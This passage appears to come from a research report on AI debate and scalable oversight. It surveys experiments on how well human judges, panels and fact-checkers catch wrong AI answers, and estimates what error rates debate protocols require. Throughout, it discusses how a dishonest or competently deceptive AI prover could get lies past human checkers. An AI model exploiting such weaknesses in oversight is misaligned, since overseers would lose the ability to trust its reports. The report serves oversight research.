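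Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Consultancy lowered it among mainstream judges and raised it among sceptics. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after consultancy (p < 0.01), but about half of this gap comes from consultancy lowering their accuracy. Among sceptics the gap was 4.7 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.2). The gap did not clearly differ between the groups in a model that accounted for each person judging several claims (p = 0.13).

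Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. Their 507 participants first stated a general belief about one of them, and about half the participants were wrong. They then chose between two specific statements. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft is likely to believe that in the 1970s the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger flights, when in fact it banned such flights. Most participants then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others questioned a single copy in a consultancy.

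The table gives the results for human judges. The p-values include a correction for the number of tests.

| What happened between the two answers | Sample | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 62.2% | 0.369 |
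| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 57.1% | 1.0 |
| Debate, with a majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

Debate corrected 19 of the 92 individual judges and misled four. Consultancy corrected 16 of 80 and misled 18. These results are good evidence that reading a debate moves people toward the truth, but weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, so it had more errors to correct. A simple comparison of the final accuracies, 57.6 percent for debate and 48.8 percent for consultancy, gives a p-value of about 0.25. With only 92 judges, 57.6 percent is not clearly better than guessing.

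The researchers asked 89 other judges about a different statement on the same topic to test whether a corrected belief carries over. For instance, after a debate about the American ban, a judge had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. These judges were right 58.4 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as those who answered the question they had read about. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 49 to 67 percent, so the result is also compatible with no benefit.

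### More confident, but not more accurate

In both experiments, one-sided advice made many judges abandon a correct answer. Mainstream judges of COVID-19 claims switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9 percent of consultancy sessions but only 8.6 percent of debates (p < 0.01). The difference was not significant for sceptics.

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, even though their accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy also rose.

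Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score to measure how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy. The score is the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always said 50 percent would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. Both groups were overconfident, especially when they claimed to be more than 80 percent sure.

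Judges' confidence still gives some information about whether they are right. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts of people who were at least 75 percent confident after a debate, accuracy rose from 61.3 to 74 percent. A threshold of 85 percent left just over a quarter of the verdicts and raised accuracy only to 75 percent.

### An adviser that is usually right

Most AI systems that people consult are right much more often than a consultant who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Rahman and colleagues found that judges were right in 84 percent of the sessions in which the consultant argued for the right answer and in 37 percent of those in which it argued for the wrong one. If people responded the same way to a consultant that was right 70 percent of the time, their accuracy would be 0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 37, or about 70 percent, which is what they achieved with debate. Under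 the same assumption, a more reliable consultant would lead to higher accuracy than these debates did.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people who knew that their AI adviser was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first study, 192 participants each answered four questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first guessed alone and then questioned GPT-3.5, an older model. When the researchers had asked the model each person's four questions directly, it had answered exactly three correctly.

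Accuracy rose from 55 percent before the conversation to 71 percent after it. People would have scored 75 percent by accepting the model's original answers, so using their own judgment made them slightly less accurate (p = 0.007).

The 192 questions that the model had answered wrongly are the real test of oversight. People got 72 of them (37.5 percent) right, about as often as Rahman and colleagues' judges resisted a consultant who argued for the wrong answer. In 20 of these 72 cases, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people had noticed contradictions in the model's replies or pieced the answer together from them. People therefore corrected only about one in five of the model's 192 errors by examining its replies in these ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently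 wrong or deceives competently.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which resembles a debate with one round. The arguments made them less inclined to adopt the model's answer. When the model was wrong, these participants were more accurate than the others (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Across all questions, they scored 73 percent and the others 69 percent, and the planned test showed no significant benefit. They were also worse calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329 (p = 0.006), the reverse of the result for COVID-19 debates. One possible reason is that people who trust an adviser that is usually right will often be both confident and correct.

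### Research that confirms the wrong answer

Short conversations with a chatbot may be a poor test of careful supervision. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, spending about 20 minutes per question researching online. Before researching, they all saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right three times in four. Half also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written that might help them check its answer.

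The list of questions did not improve accuracy, which was 73 percent with it and 74 percent without it (p = 0.19). Experts thought only about 40 percent of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. More worryingly, participants' research increased their confidence in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. This happened in both groups, and among participants who could earn a $15 bonus for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and each one that a person verifies may seem to support the conclusion.

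Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73 percent, so GPT-4's advice did not visibly improve accuracy. Two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50 and 58 percent. The group is too small for firm conclusions, but its results suggest that seeing the AI's answer makes people's scores more alike and may hold back the best performers.

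These results are less encouraging than those of a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model outperformed both the model alone and unaided people. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that people who answered factual questions correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly (p = 0.013). The difference was larger in a replication, at 3.6 and 5.8 messages (p < 0.001). One explanation is that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. This would combine their knowledge with the model's without checking its reasoning, and the advantage would disappear once the model knew everything they knew. The message counts don't prove this explanation, because hard questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. Reading-comprehension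 questions in the same data showed no such pattern.

Debate hides which answer the AI system itself prefers, but a supervisor can often guess, for example when the question is whether a model is safe. Recchia and colleagues therefore propose testing oversight methods on people who have already seen the model's answer. In 2025 they knew of no published experiment in which any method had helped human judges more than a modern frontier model that gave and defended its own answer. Carro and colleagues' experiment doesn't fill this gap, because their consultant also had to defend an answer the researchers assigned.

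### Votes and discussions

Weighted voting, which gave more confident people more weight, produced the highest accuracy among Carro and colleagues' human judges, 65.3 percent. The researchers formed the voting groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate but never met.

The same groups had also voted on their earlier answers, so most of the 20-point gain came from the debate. In the three experiments that supplied the voters, individual judges were right 58.6 percent of the time after the debate. A majority vote added about four points, and weighting the votes by confidence added about three more.

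The average also combines two kinds of group that performed differently, as jury theory predicts. After the debate, the majority was right 83.3 percent of the time in groups where most members had started with the right general belief, but only 41.7 percent of the time, or 44.4 percent with weighted votes, in groups where most had started with the wrong one. The corresponding figures for individual judges were about 70 and 44 percent, so voting improved accuracy only in the groups where most members had started with the right belief.

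Discussion did not help either. In one experiment, groups of two to four people talked in chat rooms for up to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after, while confidence rose from 66 to 71. Seven people gave up a right answer and six gave up a wrong one. In another experiment, each person talked with two AI models that defended opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which could easily be due to chance.

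These people abandoned right and wrong opinions about equally often. The evidence that correct minorities give in more easily than wrong ones comes only from panels of AI judges. The researchers instructed each AI judge to hold either a right or a wrong general belief, showed every judge the debate, and let them discuss it. The table shows how often judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer.

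| AI panel | Correct minority gave way | Incorrect minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, correct minorities gave way to the majority more often than incorrect ones, even though they had been more confident. In mixed panels, incorrect minorities gave way more often. This difference between mixed and uniform panels was statistically significant with seven judges (p < 0.001) but not with three (p = 0.21). Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3 to 64.3 percent (p = 0.006). The judges in mixed panels differed in both their models and their invented backgrounds, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

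Requiring three copies of the same model to reach a consensus lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent (p = 0.022). The loss came mainly from panels in which most judges had been told the truth. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not reliably improve any kind of AI panel.

How far this applies to people is uncertain. The AI judges were told to argue from an assigned belief and also to change their minds for good reasons, so some of their switching may reflect how a model balances conflicting instructions. A person with a sincere belief may hold out longer, or give in sooner to avoid an argument.

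### Why the remaining errors are not just slips

After a debate, judges were still wrong about 30 percent of the time on COVID-19 claims and 42 percent of the time on Carro and colleagues' questions. In the hidden-story experiments with skilled debaters, judges were wrong 12 to 16 percent of the time. The tasks and debaters differ too much for an exact comparison, but the higher error rates would matter less if the errors were random.

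Unlike slips, these errors depend on what a judge believed beforehand. Rahman and colleagues found that, among judges who started with a wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5 percent of those less than 40 percent confident in it, 50 percent of those with moderate confidence and 33.3 percent of those at least 70 percent confident. Consultancy corrected more of the most confident group, 41.9 percent, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.29). Debate's advantage over consultancy came mostly from keeping judges who started with the right answer from abandoning it.

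The same dependence appears when people know little about the topic. In Carro and colleagues' debate experiment, accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 percent among judges with a wrong general belief, and from 61.7 to 70.2 percent among judges with a right one. Debate therefore helped the judges with a wrong belief more, but they were still right less than half the time in every format. Each group had fewer than 50 members, and neither change is statistically significant on its own.

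Recchia and colleagues' second study gives the best indication of how far people share such errors, because over 100 people worked through a long set of questions. In their statistical model, belief in the right answer varied about three times as much from question to question as from person to person. If everyone had missed about a quarter of the 48 questions at random, the scores would have had a standard deviation of about six percentage points. Among those who saw only GPT-4's answer, it was four points, which suggests that people tended to miss the same questions. In the group with the extra list, the standard deviation was six points, but that doesn't rule out shared errors, because differences in ability also widen the spread.

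People also share some mistakes with AI judges. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same claims after the same debates, and it was right 69.8 percent of the time, almost as often as the human judges. If the two had erred independently, they would have agreed on about 58 percent of the claims, but they agreed on 67.9 percent. Adding an AI judge to a human jury would therefore correct some errors and introduce others, but its errors would be less independent of the humans' errors than its different origin might suggest.

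A judge can also go wrong without any prior belief. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied 369 judges of debates about detective stories. They found that changing one side's style of argument without changing the facts shifted verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points (p = 0.002).

The case for debate is therefore strongest when the alternative is a single adviser who may be arguing for either side. Debate protects people from being talked out of the truth, and it corrects more beliefs than it damages. It has a much weaker record of producing verdicts that a supervisor could treat as nearly always right, even after voting.

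In all these experiments, the researchers chose the questions, and the debaters defended the answers they were given. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe average performance, not performance on the worst questions an adversary could find.

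## What measured memory and error rates allow

The theorems don't specify how often a real person forgets, misreads or misjudges something, and the debate experiments mostly measured final verdicts. Better figures for memory and error rates come from psychology, hospitals, offices and fact-checking. The calculations below use these figures in the theorems. The resulting estimates are this report's own, and they assume that people would check an AI system's claims about as well as they did these other tasks.

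### Memory, with and without notes

Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed many kinds of experiments and concluded that people can hold about four chunks in mind at once. A chunk is a familiar unit, such as a word or a well-known date. Without rehearsal, short-term memories last only about 15 to 20 seconds, according to the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. In an experiment described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who could not silently repeat the material recalled about three chunks. A judge who is busy reading a debate can probably hold closer to three chunks than four.

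The number of bits in a chunk depends on what the chunk is. Four random digits have 10,000 possible combinations, or about 13 bits, while four words from a vocabulary of 8,000 have about 4 million billion, or 52 bits. By either measure, a person has roughly enough memory to judge Gezer's debate, but would have difficulty keeping track for hours.

Notes solve that problem, because the theory counts them as memory. A 12-digit number can mark any place in a record of a trillion symbols, so a person with a pencil has the logarithmic memory that many of the stronger results require. If the protocol depends on coin flips hidden from the prover, the notes must be hidden from the prover too. The checker also has to copy notes correctly, and notes don't help someone who must weigh six considerations at once to understand a dispute.

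Psychologists still disagree about what limits working memory. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* contrasts the theory that memory has about four separate slots with the theory that all items share a limited resource, so each is remembered less precisely as more are added. If the second theory is right, an overloaded judge will make more and more mistakes as items are added, with no definite point at which memory runs out.

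### People copy well and find errors badly

*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) combined error rates from 84 papers on medical data. Panko's *Thinking is Bad* (2008) and *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) collected figures on proofreading, spreadsheets and program code. The table combines their results.

| Task | Error rate |
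|---|---|
| Typing a value into a database | 0.29% of values wrong |
| The same, with two people typing every value | 0.14% of values wrong |
| Finding a value in a medical record and copying it out | 6.57% of values wrong |
| Calculating, writing, coding or filling in a spreadsheet cell | 1–5% wrong |
| Noticing a misspelling that isn't a word, such as "ther" | 5–15% missed |
| Noticing a wrong word, such as "live" for "love" | about 30% missed |
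| Noticing an error in a spreadsheet | about 40% missed |
| Noticing an error in program code, alone | 40–60% missed |
| Noticing an error in program code, as a group | 20–30% missed |

The spreadsheet figure comes from nine experiments with over 1,000 participants. In the inspection studies that Panko collected in 2008, people looked at every word, statement or formula, so they did not miss errors by skipping parts of the text.

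Error rates vary widely even for simple copying. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports data-entry errors at four sites of one research project. The best site had 212 errors in about 1.4 million values, or 0.015 percent, and the worst had an error rate of 2.12 percent, over 140 times as high. An error rate measured in one office may therefore be badly wrong for another.

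A judge who sees a mismatch where there is none hurts an honest prover, while one who overlooks a real mismatch helps a dishonest prover. Judging by the figures, the second error seems far more common, at least when people have to search for mismatches.

Gezer's protocol tolerates overlooked mismatches well. With six heads, if the judge notices only 60 percent of the false symbols it sees, its guaranteed chance of catching a lie drops from 1 in 12 per round to 1 in 20. Keeping the risk of false acceptance below 1 percent then takes 90 rounds instead of 53. False alarms do much more damage, because a single one ends the debate.

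### Checking what an AI system did

Fact-checking is closer to the judgments that AI oversight needs. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 online workers rated whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The workers could search the web and completed about 25 ratings an hour. Their individual ratings were right 75.1 percent of the time.

AI help can raise or lower this accuracy. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker and tested different ways of showing people its work, using the 280 sentences it was least confident about. People were right 69.3 percent of the time unaided and 73.3 percent of the time when they saw only the search results and quotations the AI had found (p = 0.023). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when it was right but less accurate when it was wrong (p < 0.001). Showing them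 two AI arguments for opposite answers, much like a one-round debate, made no significant difference.

These effects did not last. After more practice, unaided workers from the same pool were right 82.7 percent of the time on the full set of sentences. The quotations then no longer helped on the hard sentences, and people shown the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than people with no help (p = 0.004). A person's error rate can thus change with practice, so a designer cannot measure it once and treat it as a constant in a theorem.

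Reviewing the record of an AI agent's work is harder still. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology company judge the results of an AI agent's web searches, half of which were wrong. Each review took about four minutes. People were right 72.9 percent of the time with an ordinary log and 77.1 percent with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. But the paper's figures imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with each display, and that the improvement came entirely from the correct results, of which they rejected two with the log and none with the new display. When people accepted a wrong result, they were also more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the log.

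An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests one reason. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's overall procedure looked reasonable. They recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers when they saw the procedure as a flowchart and 65 percent when they saw a list of requirements. The tasks differed between the two displays, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Clear criteria and more thorough reading may reduce checkers' errors. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI read agents' complete records and marked each item on a checklist. Two students agreed on whether the agent had completed the whole task in 89.2 to 98.6 percent of cases, depending on the agent. If their errors were independent, each student was wrong in 0.7 to 5.7 percent of cases. The true rate may be higher because the students may have made some of the same errors, which would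 count as agreement.

In a working laboratory, people may leave much of the checking to other AI agents. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed a person working with a team of agents through three experiments. The person caught 12, 12 and 26 percent of the errors made by one group of agents. Other agents were also looking for errors and may have found them first, so these figures are not pure detection rates.

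### Why long checks need almost perfect readers

Many ways of saving memory make a check longer. Someone comparing a contract with its duplicate can keep a finger on each copy and read through both once. If they can use only one finger, the secret spot check takes seven rounds.

Harder problems take much longer. On an input of 1,000 symbols, the three heads that track the game in Gezer's debate can occupy 1,002³ combinations of positions, so a round can last about a billion steps. At one step per second, that is nearly 32 years.

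A judge that misread one symbol in a million, an error rate about 150 times lower than that of the best site in West Africa, would still make about 1,000 mistakes in such a round. The chance of making none is e^(−1,000), or about 10^(−434). An honest prover would practically always lose, and because false claims would be rejected too, the verdict would be worthless. To accept a true claim with 99 percent probability after 53 such rounds, the judge could misread at most about one symbol in five trillion.

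Cross-examining a computation of about a billion steps takes 33 readings, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound. If the judge has a 1 percent chance of misreading each one, the chance that all 33 are right is 0.99^33, or 72 percent. The table shows how this chance depends on the misreading rate.

| Misread | Chance that 33 readings are all right | Readings with an even chance of no slip |
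|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 13 |
| 1% | 72% | 68 |
| 0.29% (typing, average) | 91% | 238 |
| 0.015% (typing, best site) | 99.5% | about 4,700 |
| One in a million | 99.997% | about 690,000 |

Slips in cross-examination mostly help a dishonest prover. The judge uses 30 of the 33 readings only to find the step to check. If the claim is true and the prover honest, every step is correct, so a judge who goes to the wrong one still finds no error. Only slips in the last three readings can hurt the honest prover, who therefore wins at least 97 percent of the time if each reading has a 1 percent chance of a slip. If the claim is false, a slip in the first 30 readings will probably let the lie survive. The 72 percent is therefore roughly the chance of catching a lie, not the accuracy on all claims.

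The refuter must also point to the right step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that people who look for the decisive error in a failed agent run often pick a step after the one where the false belief first appeared. A refuter who makes this mistake in cross-examination could lose the debate. In 72 percent of the failed runs, something earlier in the record contradicted the error and could have supported a correct objection, but in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it.

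### Repeating readings and tolerating mismatches

For cross-examination, a little repetition is enough. If the judge reads each of the 33 bits three times, for 99 readings in total, and goes with the majority, a 1 percent slip rate per reading falls to 0.03 percent per bit. All 33 bits are then right 99 percent of the time.

Repetition also works for the long debate on paper, since the judge can read a symbol several times before moving on. If the judge slips on 1 percent of readings, reading each symbol 17 times would let an honest prover survive 53 rounds of a billion steps more than 99 percent of the time. But this would take about 900 billion readings, or over 28,000 years at one reading per second.

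A rule that takes fewer readings is to look again only after a mismatch, and to reject the claim only if seven looks in a row show one. The chance of seven false mismatches in a row is one in 100 trillion, so the judge would almost certainly not reject an honest prover's claim. The judge would still confirm a real mismatch 93 percent of the time. This rule adds only about 1 percent to the number of readings. However, it does not shorten the debate, and it cannot help a judge who has moved the finger one place too far, because every further look will be at the wrong symbol.

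Tolerating a certain number of mismatches does not work here. A judge who expects about 1,000 false mismatches per round might reject only after counting 1,100. But a dishonest prover may need just one lie per round, and one extra mismatch would not stand out among 1,000.

Tolerating some mismatches works much better for robust computations, because a false result then requires many false answers. Suppose a computation still gives the right result when up to 20 percent of its answers are false, and a person checks randomly chosen answers with a 5 percent chance of error on each. On average, an honest record will show mismatches in about 5 percent of checks, and a record that leads to a false result will show them in at least 23 percent. If the person makes 80 checks and rejects the record at ten or more mismatches, the chance of a wrong verdict is below 1 percent for either kind of record.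 At the fact-checkers' pace, 80 checks would take a little over three hours.

If people erred 25 percent of the time, like the unaided fact-checkers, the expected shares would be 25 and 35 percent, and telling them apart would take about 450 checks, or 18 hours. That estimate assumes every error is a random slip. If people consistently got more than 20 percent of the questions wrong, no number of checks would be enough to tell them apart.

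### How many judges it would take

If judges erred independently and at the same rate on every question, a majority vote among enough judges could be reliable at almost any of the measured accuracies. The next table gives the number of judges needed to bring the majority's error below 1 percent. These numbers are lower than the general majority formula would give because they are calculated from exact or nearly exact probabilities.

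| Task | One judge is right | Independent judges needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI debates about a hidden story | 88% | 7 |
| Fact-checking without help | 75.1% | 19 |
| Debates about COVID-19, mainstream judges | 71.1% | 29 |
| Debates about unfamiliar science | 57.6% | about 230 |
| Recognizing an agent's wrong result | 54% | about 780 |

The last two numbers are very uncertain because they come from 92 verdicts and 24 wrong results per display, and because a small change in accuracy near 50 percent changes them a lot. Even 230 judgments of a single question would take about nine hours of work at the fact-checkers' pace, and reading a debate takes longer than rating a sentence.

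Measurements of real panels show how far the assumption of independence can be trusted.

| Panel | One person | If errors were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges voting after a science debate | 58.6% | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| Five or six fact-checkers voting | 75.1% | about 90% | 80.6% |
| The same with AI-selected evidence, on hard sentences | 75.1% | about 90% | 84.5% |
| Three people pooling the spreadsheet errors they found | about 60% | 94% | 81–83% |
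| Two people typing the same data | 99.71% | over 99.999% | 99.86% |

In the first row, Carro and colleagues' panels did almost exactly as well as independent judges would have, but with only 72 groups of three, the result is also compatible with no gain. The fact-checkers gained 5.5 points from voting, while independent judges would have gained about 15. With AI-selected evidence they gained 9.4 points, although some of them had taken part in the earlier experiments and may have benefited from practice.

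The spreadsheet figures come from *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), which combined the results of people who had worked alone, and from an earlier experiment it cites, in which people met in groups. Those groups gained only by pooling the errors their members had already found. The 60 percent for one person is the average from Panko's nine experiments, so the comparison is approximate.

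When two people type the same data and someone resolves their disagreements, an average of about one value in 700 is still wrong. If two typists each had the average error rate of 0.29 percent and made errors independently, both would get the same value wrong for fewer than one value in 100,000. The two averages come from different sets of studies, and some errors may have entered while someone was resolving disagreements. Handwriting that everyone misreads would also raise the measured rate.

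In hospitals, a second check may not be independent of the first. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes an observational study in which nurses did the required double-check over 90 percent of the time, but only about 1 percent of the checks were fully independent. In most cases the second nurse already knew what the first had found, and such checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with a single check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a training simulation, staff completed a median of one of the seven double-check items, and only 55 percent noticed a patient's documented allergy.

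Judges on a panel for AI supervision would therefore have to work separately, without seeing each other's verdicts. This prevents them from picking up each other's errors but doesn't remove the errors they share from the start.

### When most people are wrong

Majority voting makes the result worse on questions that most people get wrong. If each of three judges is right 44 percent of the time, their majority should be right 41 percent of the time. This is close to the 41.7 percent that Carro and colleagues measured in groups where most members had started with a wrong general belief.

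An average accuracy above 50 percent can hide questions that people get wrong more often than right. If people are right 70 percent of the time on half of the questions and 44 percent on the other half, their average is 57 percent. The 70 and 44 percent figures are roughly the accuracies, after a debate, of judges with right and wrong general beliefs, respectively.

| Judges | Majority right on the first half | Majority right on the second half | Overall |
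|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 44% | 57% |
| 3 | 78% | 41% | 60% |
| 15 | 95% | 32% | 63% |
| 231 | nearly 100% | 3% | 52% |

A designer who knew only the 57 percent figure would expect a jury of 231 to be right about 98 percent of the time, but a jury that size does worse than a jury of three.

Irving's rule, which lets the refuter overwrite a share ε of the answers, gives some protection, but at the measured error rates the prover needs a large margin to be certain of winning. If panels judged scientific studies no better than unaided fact-checkers judged sentences, ε would have to be about 20 percent. To be certain of winning on the claim that at least 200 of 400 studies are sound, the prover would then need at least 360 to be sound, compared with 240 at an ε of 5 percent. Some of the fact-checkers' errors were slips that a larger panel would remove, so 20 percent may be too high for ordinary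 questions, though it may be too low for questions that a debater selects.

AI judges can take over part of the checking. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time by itself. When people with AI-selected evidence voted on the 280 sentences it was least sure about, overall accuracy rose to 91.3 percent. This is one of the better results for combined human and AI judgment, but about nine sentences in 100 were still misjudged. The method also relies on the AI system to report honestly when it is unsure.

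### Why a verdict is not the error rate the theorems need

The theorems depend on the chance that a person answers the last disputed question wrongly. An accuracy of 88 percent in a debate experiment does not justify using 12 percent for that chance, which could be much lower or much higher.

The judge's own error rate could be lower than the 12 percent of verdicts that were wrong, because the honest debater was partly at fault for many of them. The judge also has to make several smaller judgments to reach each verdict. If ten judgments all had to be right for a correct verdict, 88 percent accuracy would mean an error rate of only 1.3 percent for each.

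The share of questions a judge cannot settle could be higher than the 12 percent answered wrongly, because a judge with two options can guess. Someone who knew the answer to 76 percent of the questions and tossed a coin for the rest would be right 88 percent of the time, but could not settle 24 percent of the questions. The share could also be higher with trained debaters, who would look for questions that people get wrong.

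Overall accuracy reflects both false acceptances and false rejections, but soundness depends only on false acceptances. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants were right 72.9 percent of the time with the ordinary log, but they accepted 46 percent of the wrong results. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how much repeating the check would reduce the error.

Researchers could measure the error rate that the theorems require by training debaters to win, collecting the final questions their debates lead to, and keeping those with known answers. Several people would then answer each question separately, and some would answer it again after forgetting their first answer. Differences between a person's two answers would indicate slips, while wrong answers that most people gave twice would indicate systematic errors. This method would leave out the hardest questions, because nobody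 knows their answers.

### What each model requires of a person

The last table compares the models' assumptions with what the measurements support. All the models also require that the person can tell whether the record has been altered, and the debates require a refuter that tries to win.

| Model | What it assumes of the person | Do the data support this? | What the person could check |
|---|---|---|---|
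| Secret spot check with one prover | Remembers a few items and never misreads | Memory yes, reading only with rechecks | Whether two fairly short texts match |
| Gezer's debate with six heads | The same, over billions of steps | No | Almost nothing by hand; formal problems in P if a trusted program is the judge |
| Fingerprints of a data stream | Makes no mistake in long arithmetic | No | Only what a trusted program calculates |
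| Cross-examination of a formal computation | Follows a ten-digit address and reads three values | Yes, with notes and repeated readings | A computation of a billion steps, if the refuter finds the wrong one |
| Cross-examination that ends in a human judgment | Usually answers the disputed question correctly, or belongs to a panel that does | For many ordinary questions; unknown for questions a debater selects | Tasks in which most people would judge every step correctly |
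| Random checks on a robust computation | Is consistently wrong on less than a known share of questions | The share is unknown; panels of fact-checkers were wrong on 15 to 19 percent | Conclusions that would survive more wrong answers than that |
| Robust argument with five levels | Errs on fewer than about one final question in 1,000 | For careful copying, but not for judgment | Arguments with few levels, on questions people judge well |
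| Refuter may overwrite a share ε of the answers | Is wrong on at most ε of the relevant questions | Possibly, if ε is large | Claims that are true by a wide margin |
| Large independent jury | Shares no error with most other jurors | No | Questions without a widespread misconception |
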